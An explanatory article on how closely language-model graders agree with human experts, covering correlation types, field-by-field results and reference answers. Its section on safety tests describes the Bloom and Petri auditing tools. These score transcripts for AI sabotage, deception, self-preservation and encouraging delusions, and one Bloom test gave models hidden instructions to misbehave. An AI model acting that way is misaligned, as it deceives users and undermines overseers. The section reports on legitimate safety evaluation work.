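These figures probably don't measure agreement with people. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same collection of prompts and responses, whose reference scores came from GPT-5. If the two studies share those scores, the main experiment compared GPT-5 with itself, and a correlation of 0.47 is surprisingly low. GPT-5.2's much better result is another reason not to treat 21% as typical of a strong grader. The gap between the pooled and within-prompt correlations is better supported. It appeared with every grader, and there was a smaller gap on mathematics problems with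 objectively correct answers (0.38 pooled and 0.30 within prompts).

### Why averages agree better than single scores

System-level correlations are usually much higher than the other two. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, calculated all three for SummEval, which has summaries of 100 articles by 16 systems. These are the Spearman correlations with experts' scores for factual consistency:

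| Grader | Within each article | Pooled | Between system averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.153 | 0.137 | 0.744 |
| ChatGPT | 0.435 | 0.425 | 0.833 |

ROUGE-1 looks nearly useless in the first two columns but quite good in the third. Pooling didn't raise the correlation here, probably because the articles differed less in difficulty than Chatbot Arena's prompts do.

The system figure is higher because averaging cancels random errors. Suppose the chatbots' true average quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and every score from the grader or the expert contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On a single question, the expected correlation across chatbots is

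0.3² / (0.3² + 1²) = 0.09 / 1.09 = 0.08

Averaging over 100 questions divides the error variance by 100, so the correlation between averages is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90, although the grader is no more accurate on any single answer. This helps explain why Mistral 7B, in the test by Thakur and colleagues, was much better at ranking models than at marking single answers.

If the grader also favours some chatbots' styles, and this bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the correlation in the example falls from 0.90 to 0.65. Adding more questions cannot raise it above 0.71.

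System-level correlation can also be high when the individual labels are very poor. In a test of search engines, *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) kept an initial 256 human judgments and assumed that every other document was irrelevant. The resulting labels agreed with human labels less than expected by chance (an alpha of −0.34), yet the ranking of the search engines still correlated at 0.70 with the human ranking.

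### What a handful of systems can show

SummEval has 1,600 summaries, but its system-level correlation is calculated from only 16 pairs of averages. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-1's correlation of 0.744 is about 0.39 to 0.91. Small changes to the grader can therefore change the system-level correlation a lot. When Gao, Ruan and colleagues added definitions and step-by-step instructions to ChatGPT's prompt, its system-level correlation for consistency fell from 0.833 to −0.149, while the within-article correlation fell only from 0.435 to 0.338.

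The system-level correlation can also make a grader look better compared with people. For fluency, ChatGPT's system-level correlation was 0.889, above the 0.843 of one of the three experts. Within articles, ChatGPT's correlation was 0.419 and the same expert's was 0.847. The expert's was higher partly because the average used for comparison included the expert's own scores.

This makes system-level correlation a poor way to choose between graders. Gao, Hu and colleagues split their datasets in half at random and ranked the 32 graders on each half by Spearman correlation. The two rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.77 when they pooled all the scores and 0.49 when they used system averages. Pooling gave the most consistent rankings, but as the translation example shows, pooled correlation partly measures how well a grader distinguishes hard prompts from easy ones.

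Agreement with the human ranking of systems can vary widely with the grader. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models compare pairs of responses from 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems. Kappa with the human votes was low for every grader, from 0.05 to 0.30. Kendall's tau with the human ranking of the systems was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. The median tau was 0.67, though Han and Kim had predicted before the experiment that it would be above 0.8.

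The gap between 0.89 and 0.67 amounts to four of the 36 pairs of systems, so it is weak evidence that one grader is better. Luna's result is harder to dismiss. People had a fairly clear preference in 23 pairs, and in 16 of those Luna's verdicts didn't reliably give the same winner at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. Haiku failed on only one. These were pairwise verdicts. Each contest had a single vote from an ordinary user, so a low kappa partly reflects the voters' inconsistency.

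The official measure in the 2024 and 2025 translation competitions makes some allowance for systems that are close in quality. It uses p-values to account for how clear the difference is between each pair of systems (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

### When errors favour one side

Scoring two chatbots too leniently by the same amount doesn't change the comparison between them, but unequal errors can. Suppose chatbot A is truly 0.3 points better than chatbot B. If the grader scores A 0.1 points too high and B 0.6 points too high, B's score will be 0.2 points higher than A's.

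In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied this in factual question answering. They chose between four rules for stating how likely a model's answer is to be correct. One rule used the model's own stated confidence, two adjusted it, and one gave every answer the same probability. The best rule has the lowest Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

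If a grader gives an answer the score s and the human label is y, the grader's error shifts the comparison between rules a and b by

−2(p_a − p_b)(s − y)

For one correct answer, an adjusted rule gave a probability of 0.72 and the model itself gave 1.00. Mistakenly scoring that answer 0 instead of 1 shifts the comparison by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56 in favour of the adjusted rule, which was less confident. The mistake would have had no effect on the comparison if both had given the same probability.

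The researchers compared six pairs of rules on each of eight groups of answers. They averaged four runs of a grader with a five-point scale to separate its systematic errors from random ones. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the grader, the systematic errors shifted the measured difference between rules in the opposite direction from the difference found with human labels in 29 of the 48 combinations. With MiniMax M3.1 Flash, they did so in 21. When the grader named only the type of error and a fixed table converted that into a score, this happened in four combinations with each model.

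Grading errors that work against a difference don't always reverse it. On the pooled answers from this pilot, both five-point graders led to the same choice of rule as the human labels. But in one smaller group, DeepSeek led to the wrong rule in every run. When the researchers shuffled its scores among comparable answers, keeping the size of the errors the same, the wrong choice survived in only 8.2% of cases, so it was mostly due to which answers had the errors.

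The eight groups overlap, so the counts of 29 and 21 describe these graders and are not a statistical test. The graders also saw a list of reference answers. Pooling does not guarantee that a grader will favour the same rule as the human labels. On 144 answers to new questions, the five-point DeepSeek grader favoured a different rule even when all the answers were pooled, although the rules were close.

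### Which figure supports which claim

| What the developer wants to do | What to check against the experts |
|---|---|
| Choose one of several responses to a prompt | Within-prompt correlation, ties and recovery |
| Rank models | System-level correlation or share of pairs in the right order, using models as similar as those to be ranked |
| Report a model's average score | Signed average difference for that model |
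| Find one chatbot's weakest answers | Correlation across that chatbot's answers to different questions |

A grader can rank sets of responses well and still get their average scores wrong. Landesberg and Narayan adjusted a grader's scores to match the reference scores on one model's responses, then applied the same adjustment to four other sets. It worked for three. The fourth set contained deliberately unhelpful responses, and its average was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, although it still ranked last.

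Landesberg estimates that, in this benchmark, a grader used for best-of-N selection would need a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to recover half of the possible gain and 0.76 to recover three-quarters. These thresholds depend on how many candidates there are and how much they differ, so a developer should measure recovery directly on the kind of responses the grader will choose between.

A paper that reports a correlation should state how many prompts and systems it covers, which scores went into each calculation, and whether the figure is an average of several correlations. A label such as "item-level" isn't enough, because similar labels can refer to different calculations. Gao, Hu and colleagues use "item-level" for correlations across one system's outputs, while Deutsch and colleagues use "group-by-item" for correlations among different systems' translations of the same sentence.

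## How closely graders have matched experts, field by field

A grader that correlates at 0.86 with people in one field isn't necessarily better than one that correlates at 0.50 in another, because studies differ in how they pool scores and choose responses. Some studies don't report correlations. RAND's results for school essays and biology questions, for example, are average errors. It makes more sense to compare results within a study, and then to look for what the good results have in common.

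### Medicine

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviews 134 studies published up to February 2026 and compares correlations between graders and experts from 13 of them. The correlations, ten Pearson and three Spearman, range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The median doesn't describe reference-free grading in particular, because some graders in the review had a reference answer or patient records to check against. It may also overstate agreement, because the other 121 studies contributed no correlation, and researchers whose graders did badly may have been less willing to report one.

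The highest figure comes from DeepSeek-R1, which graded AI systems' behaviour on one part of a rubric for psychosocial safety. The low figures are mostly for open-ended counselling and for clinical texts graded on several qualities at once. GPT-4o, for instance, reached 0.48 on counselling responses that it rated on five subjective aspects of safety. Psychological safety appears near both ends of the range, so the subject alone can't explain the spread.

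Medical researchers sometimes check a grader on very few answers. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, four clinicians reviewed the grader's scores on nine answers that the researchers had picked to span average scores from 1.8 to 4.8. With nine answers, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and the wide range of scores makes a high correlation easier to get.

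*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test that is close to the tablet example. Community health workers in Rwanda submitted 524 questions, and five language models and local clinicians gave about 3,000 answers. Six Rwandan general practitioners then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. The doctors worked in two groups of three. In each group, two doctors scored every answer independently, and the third led a discussion of any scores more than one point apart.

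Five models graded the same answers with the same rubric. Their prompt contained four examples of human scores but no reference answers. The researchers counted a grader as matching the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them on four of the 11 criteria, Google's medical model MedGemma on three, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. The paper gives conflicting counts for GPT-5, two and one. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

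A match on this test means only that the scores were about right on average. Agreement on individual answers was weak. Kendall's tau-b averaged 0.24 between a grader and a doctor, 0.37 between two doctors and 0.51 between two graders. Disagreement among the doctors probably doesn't fully explain the low agreement between graders and doctors, because a perfect grader would normally agree with one doctor better than a second doctor does. The doctors' discussions had also raised their figure by removing the largest differences.

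Combining the graders helped a little. A weighted panel matched the doctors on five criteria, but the researchers chose the weights to fit those same doctors' scores. With equal weights, the panel matched the doctors on only one criterion.

All five graders did badly at judging potential for demographic bias, meaning unfair treatment of patients because of their age, sex, ethnicity or income. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score, although the local doctors saw bias in some answers. The graders didn't fail in this way when judging understanding of the local context, so unfamiliarity with Rwanda is not an obvious explanation. If the doctors marked down only a few answers, a grader could easily match most of their scores exactly and still miss the bias.

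Most graders also did worse on the 108 questions in Kinyarwanda. The average gap between their scores and the doctors' was 0.24 points larger for MedGemma, 0.12 larger for GPT-5 and 0.05 larger for Claude, but 0.13 smaller for GPT-OSS. The reason to use such graders anyway is their price. The doctors cost $9.17 per answer, while Claude, the most expensive grader, cost about 12 cents.

*HealthBench* reported a much better result, with GPT-4.1 matching doctors on all 34 criteria examined, as Williams and colleagues point out. In that benchmark, doctors write separate criteria for each conversation, such as naming a particular medicine and its dose, and the grader only decides whether the answer meets each one. In the Rwandan study, the graders had to work out what medical consensus required. This fits the earlier finding that criteria help most when they add something the model wouldn't otherwise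 apply. But the two projects also used different graders, doctors and scales, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the rubric.

Agreement was also high on a clearly defined classification task. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader and physicians sorted an AI system's answers to real patients' questions about surgery into the same four categories. They agreed on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.85, and the grader was neither more lenient nor harsher than the physicians overall. This is strong evidence that the grader can apply those four categories, but not that it could tell a 3 from a 4 on a general quality scale.

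### Research quality

British universities regularly have to pick their best research for a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework, which judges it on originality, significance and rigour. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict the ratings that the University of Sheffield's information school had given 58 journal articles by its own staff. Two colleagues had reviewed each article, and a senior team had then agreed on one of four ratings.

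GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article without a reference answer, using instructions adapted from the national assessment. The researchers ran each combination of model and input 30 times, averaged the scores, and calculated one Spearman correlation per combination across the 58 articles. All the correlations were positive and broadly moderate, and all but one were clearly different from zero. GPT-4o had the three highest.

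The models' input made little difference. One version contained only the title and abstract, and two others contained the text, one with the reference list and one without. Gemini also received PDFs, the only version with the text, figures and references together. No version was consistently best, and the PDFs gave the third-lowest correlation. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models guess the rating instead of evaluating the research, since nobody can properly check a study's rigour from its abstract.

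The PDF result adds less to this argument than it seems to, because only Gemini received PDFs and it gave a 3 in 95.2% of the 1,740 PDF runs. That leaves only 83 other scores, about 1.4 per article, to rank the 58 articles. With so little variation, a low correlation is unsurprising, however well Gemini could judge the articles.

The comparison between abstracts and full text is better evidence, but with only 58 articles, the confidence intervals were too wide to show which model or input was best. Langfeldt and colleagues also mention two other explanations. An abstract may sum up the merits of a paper that has already passed peer review, and models can have trouble finding the relevant information in a long document. If the second explanation is right, a newer model might do better with the full text.

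GPT-4o's written reports make it more plausible that it was guessing. When it had only an abstract, it sometimes criticised a study for leaving out details that were in the full article. In another case, the human reviewers thought a study's results might be useful where it was done but were unlikely to matter elsewhere. GPT-4o, with the full text, wrote that the study fell just short of world-leading significance. Researchers rarely write that their results matter only locally, so a model that relies on the text has little basis for a low score.

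The GPT models' average scores were all above 3 out of 4, and no range of scores corresponded to a single departmental rating, so the averages were more useful for ranking articles than for rating them. The correlations might have been higher on a more varied collection of articles, because the staff had submitted what they considered their best work.

### Language tasks

JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets by Bavaresco and colleagues, has more than 70,000 items with human judgments and shows how much one model's agreement with people can vary from task to task. On the 15 sets of ratings on a scale, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with the human ratings averaged 0.50, while the next best model, Mixtral-8x22B, averaged 0.44. The researchers calculated each correlation over the items in a dataset and, when people had rated several qualities, averaged the results.

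The table shows GPT-4o's results on some of these datasets. The last column is the correlation between a typical single rater and the combined human ratings.

| What people rated | GPT-4o | Typical rater |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in everyday dialogues (DailyDialog) | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Replies in telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Translations from English to German, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
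| Translations from Chinese to English, 2020 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Chatbot replies about a topic (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Chatbot replies in character (Persona Chat) | 0.22 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o came close to a typical rater on news summaries but was far behind on the chatbot replies. Its best result was 0.82, for steps of reasoning in mathematics problems. On the SummEval news summaries it reached only 0.35, compared with 0.54 for Mixtral-8x22B. Asking for reasoning first, adding examples and rewording the instructions did not consistently improve agreement.

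All the models agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text. The lower agreement on machine-written text matters because developers mostly use graders on it. However, the two kinds of text came from different datasets with different tasks, so the gap may not be caused by who wrote the text.

Agreement on machine translation was much lower for translations from 2023 than for those from 2020. GPT-4o's correlations with professional ratings were 0.63 and 0.54 on the 2020 data, but 0.22 for English to German and 0.17 for Chinese to English on the 2023 data. The other leading models' correlations on the 2023 data were between 0.14 and 0.23. Agreement was low for English to German even though the 2023 prompt included a reference translation. One likely reason for the drop is that translation systems had improved by 2023, which would have left fewer bad translations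 for a grader to recognise, but Bavaresco and colleagues didn't test this.

*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLLUX, a Russian-language benchmark that comes closer to everyday chatbot use. Experts wrote 2,100 prompts from scratch, covering tasks from poetry to programming, and seven models produced 11,500 answers. Panels of specialists scored each answer on an average of about 16 detailed criteria, mostly from 0 to 2, and a general panel helped with the less specialised ones. Two to five people scored each criterion. The scoring took more than 24,000 hours and cost about $262,000, which is why few comparison sets are this thorough.

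The graders saw a prompt, an answer and one criterion with its score descriptions, but no reference answer. On a test set of tasks such as literary writing and recommendations, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.67 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.65. These figures appear to pool scores for different tasks and criteria, so some of the agreement may come from the graders giving higher scores on criteria that chatbots usually meet, just as easy questions raised the pooled correlation in the tablet example.

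Agreement also depended on which model wrote the answers. GPT-4o's correlation with experts was 0.77 for answers by OpenAI's o1 and 0.62 for answers to the same prompts by T-pro, a Russian model. A grader that agrees well with experts on one chatbot's answers may therefore not agree as well on another's.

Martynov and colleagues also trained two graders on artificial prompts and answers that DeepSeek-R1 had scored. The larger one, with 32 billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.63 on the test set, nearly as high as DeepSeek-R1 itself, even though it hadn't been trained on those tasks. A multilingual version of Prometheus reached only 0.02, which suggests that it couldn't process the format or the language at all.

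### Safety tests and alignment audits

Developers also use graders to look for unwanted behaviour in whole conversations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that measures one chosen behaviour at a time, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions. One model invents situations that might provoke the behaviour and acts them out with the model under test. A grader then reads each transcript on its own, without a reference answer, and scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the behaviour appeared.

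To check the grader, the developers hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the developers' scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. By the approximation used in the previous section, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.75 to 0.92 and 0.57 to 0.86, which overlap, so the test doesn't firmly establish which model is better. The developers had also improved the grading prompt by studying mistakes these two models made, which probably gave those models an advantage over the other nine.

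The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, so there are only three or four for each. The correlation of 0.86 is therefore evidence that the grader works across a mixture of behaviours, but very little evidence about any one of them. A researcher who wants to measure sabotage would have to label more transcripts about it.

Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most at the two ends of the scale. This suits the tool, because its main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7, and confusing a 1 with a 3 does not change that share. The model and the labellers rarely put the same transcript at opposite ends. When they did, the transcript was often very technical or the behaviour was borderline.

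To test repeatability, the developers had each of 50 transcripts scored five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably, especially in tests of self-preservation and of whether a model's stated reasoning was honest. A grader whose scores vary that much could count a behaviour as present on one run and absent on the next if the transcript is near the cut-off of 7.

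Gupta and colleagues also tested the tool without human scores, by giving models hidden instructions to behave in ten unusual ways. They compared 50 transcripts from each altered model with 50 from the same model without the instructions. The tool found a clear difference for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found on reading the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. These results are reassuring about the tool as a whole, but differences between groups are much easier to detect than errors in single scores.

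Anthropic has used a related tool, Petri, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri explores a model's behaviour more broadly, and its graders score each conversation on many qualities, including deception and cooperation with harmful requests. People then review the conversations that the graders flag as most concerning. This review can catch false alarms, but people may never read a conversation that the graders wrongly scored as harmless.

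Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from three graders made by different companies: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each scored 362 transcripts for every model under test. The report gives no figure for agreement with human labels. Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models, because the absolute values depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke a behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

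Judging safety research seems to be harder than recognising bad behaviour. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model matched experts' choices on 60% of 92 pairs of safety proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

### When to expect high agreement

Graders usually agree with experts more often when the criteria are concrete. In one study in the healthcare review, the grader checked individual statements in summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements. In another, which used a more subjective rubric for mental-health counselling, agreement was 73%. But even concrete criteria can be hard to apply. The lowest agreement rate in the review, 66%, comes from a task in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a match between biomedical terms was correct, too broad, too narrow or wrong. Telling "correct" from "too broad" takes detailed knowledge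 of the terms.

Agreement also tends to be higher when the responses range from very good to very bad. A developer comparing several decent answers should therefore expect a lower correlation than the 0.86 in *Bloom*, where the grader did best on clear cases.

The experts' agreement with one another also matters, and JUDGE-BENCH has examples of both high and low agreement. When people judged whether summaries were factually consistent, a typical rater had a kappa of 0.74 with the combined judgment, and GPT-4o reached 0.72. When they judged the safety of chatbot conversations, the typical rater's kappa was only about 0.3, and GPT-4o's was below −0.2, which is worse than chance. The random answers that stood in for refusals can't explain the negative kappa, because they would pull it towards zero, not below. GPT-4o must have applied a different standard from the raters at least some of the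 time.

A model can disagree with people even when those people agree with each other. For yes-or-no judgments of the Persona Chat replies, the typical rater reached a kappa of 0.88, while GPT-4o reached 0.24.

A grader that agrees well with experts on ordinary items may still miss subtle errors. The healthcare review describes a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts but fell to 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered.

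## Responses the grader could not have judged from its own knowledge

A grader without a reference answer has to work out for itself whether a response is right. Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, and a chatbot says yes. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and with some of these tablets it can damage the kidneys, so the answer deserves a low score. But a grader that wrongly treats ibuprofen as harmless will probably give it a high score, and may mark down a correct answer for alarming the patient.

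The simplest grader of this kind would work out its own answer, accept every response that agrees with it, and reject the rest. On questions it answers correctly, all its verdicts would be right. On the others, it would reject every correct response and accept every response that repeats its mistake, so it would be right only when it rejects a response that is wrong in a different way.

Real graders are less rigid, but their own answers seem to influence them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in short factual answers without any source material. It flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The researchers suspect that seeing the question led the model to produce its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts were also worded differently, so this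 isn't certain.

A grader with no firm answer of its own tends to give high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on single responses and found that their scores bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look good in isolation. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, reports a similar result. Fourteen models checked feedback on 366 faulty computer programs, and most of them nearly always accepted it, whether or not it was correct.

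### Splitting the results by what the grader knows

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a grader's own knowledge matters. Six models each answered 200 questions, 160 on business and finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people used a checked reference answer to mark each response as correct, incorrect or not sure. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses that received no clear verdict.

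Five of the six models then graded the responses one at a time as correct or incorrect. They did this with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with one written by people. Each grader had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table shows agreement with the human labels as kappa, which corrects for chance. The figures come from the version revised in April 2026.

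| Grader | Its own answer was | No reference | Self-written reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
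| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't. Phi 4's fell from 0.48 to 0.03, which is hardly better than chance. A human-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa to 0.59 on the questions it could answer and 0.81 on those it couldn't. GPT-4o got few questions wrong, so the confidence intervals for that group are wide, but the interval without a reference (roughly 0.02 to 0.30) doesn't overlap the one with a reference (roughly 0.68 to 0.94).

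Kappa can be low because nearly all the responses to hard questions are wrong. That can't explain the whole result, since GPT-4o graded the same responses far better with the reference, but it may explain why kappa with the reference was higher on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong. F1, the measure that *MENLO* averaged over its five grades, was nearly equal for the two groups of questions (0.86 and 0.84).

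The experiment favours the human-written reference somewhat. The people who labelled the responses had the same reference and were told to treat it as correct. If it contained a mistake, both they and the grader would have followed the mistake, which would have raised agreement. The researchers had the finance references checked at least twice, so shared mistakes probably account for only a small part of the gain.

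A good reference can matter more than a good model. Across all questions, the small Qwen model reached a kappa of 0.63 when given human-written references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with references it had written itself. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models could accurately grade answers to a question they had themselves answered wrongly, if they were given the right answer.

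### How a good overall figure hides the weak group

Without a reference, GPT-4o's overall kappa was 0.47, almost the same as its kappa on the questions it could answer. A developer who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to suspect that kappa was 0.16 on the questions GPT-4o could not answer.

One reason is that the weak group is smaller, since GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Another is that pooling raises kappa when some questions are easier than others, much as it raises correlation. Suppose pharmacists accept 80 of 100 answers to easy questions and 20 of 100 answers to hard ones. A grader accepts the same number in each group but picks them at random, so its verdicts reflect only how hard the question is. In each group, it should agree with the pharmacists on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of answers, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Over all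 200 answers, agreement is still 68%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36.

Something like this seems to have happened with Phi 4. Writing its own references raised its overall kappa from 0.27 to 0.47, but the table shows no improvement in either group. The wrong references probably led it to reject most responses to the hard questions, and most of those responses were wrong. A developer who saw only the overall figure might conclude that self-written references had solved the problem.

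The questions a grader judges poorly include those that matter most for comparing strong models, because strong models all get the easy ones right. A grader that is weaker than the models it grades will be least reliable on the questions where those models differ.

### Why the reference has to be correct

A reference answer written by the grader can't supply knowledge the grader lacks. Such references helped Llama and Qwen a little on the questions the graders had got wrong, but didn't help the other three graders. When GPT-4o compared two responses to a question it had got wrong, using its own reference lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16.

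Model-written references can also introduce errors into a benchmark. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's original references for mathematics and reasoning, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference contains a sign error that gives an area of 0, and it states that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3, so a grader that followed this reference would reject every correct answer.

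Graders rejected many correct responses when the researchers deliberately gave them wrong references. Unrelated references didn't have this effect, so a nearly right reference can mislead a grader more than an obviously irrelevant one. The physics graders that Yeadon and colleagues tested also made much larger errors when the prompt contained a deliberately wrong solution.

Who wrote the reference matters much less. GPT-4o answers that people had judged correct worked nearly as well as human-written ones. Using them could save a developer a lot of time, because checking an answer is quicker than writing one, and each finance question in the study took about an hour to create. However, a model tends to favour its own responses even more when it grades against a reference it wrote.

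### Do newer models solve the problem?

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that grader models still accepted too many wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Working in three languages, they first tested what the models knew about the task, then added the reference answer at different positions in the prompt. Adding it reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with a sample of human labels.

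A stronger model can answer more questions, so it has to guess less often. A newer model could probably answer many of the finance questions that GPT-4o got wrong. Questions that even the newest models can't answer from memory are a harder test.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 such questions about perovskite solar cells. Some ask for a figure from one paper, and others for a count, median or trend across many papers. A program calculated the right answers from 45,441 records of real devices, so the comparison doesn't depend on human graders. Six systems, all built on the same small model, gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three models then graded the answers with different material in the prompt. These are their kappas with the calculated truth:

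| Grader | Question and answer only | With the material the system had retrieved | With the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.621 |

When none of the models was given the right answer, Claude graded far better than the small models, but still worse than the smallest model did when given the right answer. The retrieved material hardly helped Claude, because at most eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. On questions about comparisons and trends, Claude's kappa was at most 0.09 without the right answer and about 0.9 with it.

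With the retrieved material, Claude estimated the systems' accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, but its individual verdicts were much less accurate. It rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. These errors nearly cancelled in the average because wrong answers were about four times as common. Rejecting correct answers lowered the estimate by 6.8 points (0.332 × 20.4), and accepting wrong ones raised it by 7.1 points (0.089 × 79.6).

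The errors didn't cancel out for every system. One of the six could query the database of devices, and its answers were especially convincing. Without the right answer or the retrieved material, Claude accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 66.4%, when it was actually 52.6%. Claude accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers when it saw the queries and their results, and 0.8% when it saw the right answer. Qwen3-14B made a worse mistake by giving the top rank to the system that looked nothing up and was right only 4.2% of the time.

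Few developers ask questions as hard as these, so the gap should be smaller for ordinary advice about tablets. Difficulty with statistics isn't the whole explanation, because Claude still accepted 35% of the wrong answers when a question asked only for a figure from a single paper. Papers on solar cells report results for many devices, and a plausible number may belong to the wrong device.

A stronger model can't make up for a missing source text either. Kumar and colleagues tested three models, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 or more, on 1,100 claims, with and without the documents needed to check them. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a model flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

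In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had found didn't give the cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash read this reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. But the first passage gave a price range per square foot, and the model flagged the error when given that passage.

Revising a response based on such a grader's criticism can also make it worse. In another experiment, models revised their responses using comments from a grader that hadn't seen the instructions, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise but given no comments, the share rose from 84% to 87%. Most graders in use do see the user's request, but in a smaller test, comments from a grader that saw the request without the detailed requirements were nearly as harmful.

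### When a reference doesn't help

A reference is most useful when a question has one right answer. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to factual questions. The grader's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the source nor a reference, 0.852 with the source, and 0.919 with the reference instead. Part of the gain is expected, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to accept. But the reference also helped the grader catch slightly more wrong answers, 88% compared with 85%.

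On news summaries, the reference did harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for factual errors in 632 sentences with different material in front of it:

| What the grader saw besides the summary | Correct sentences it flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
| A reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and a reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

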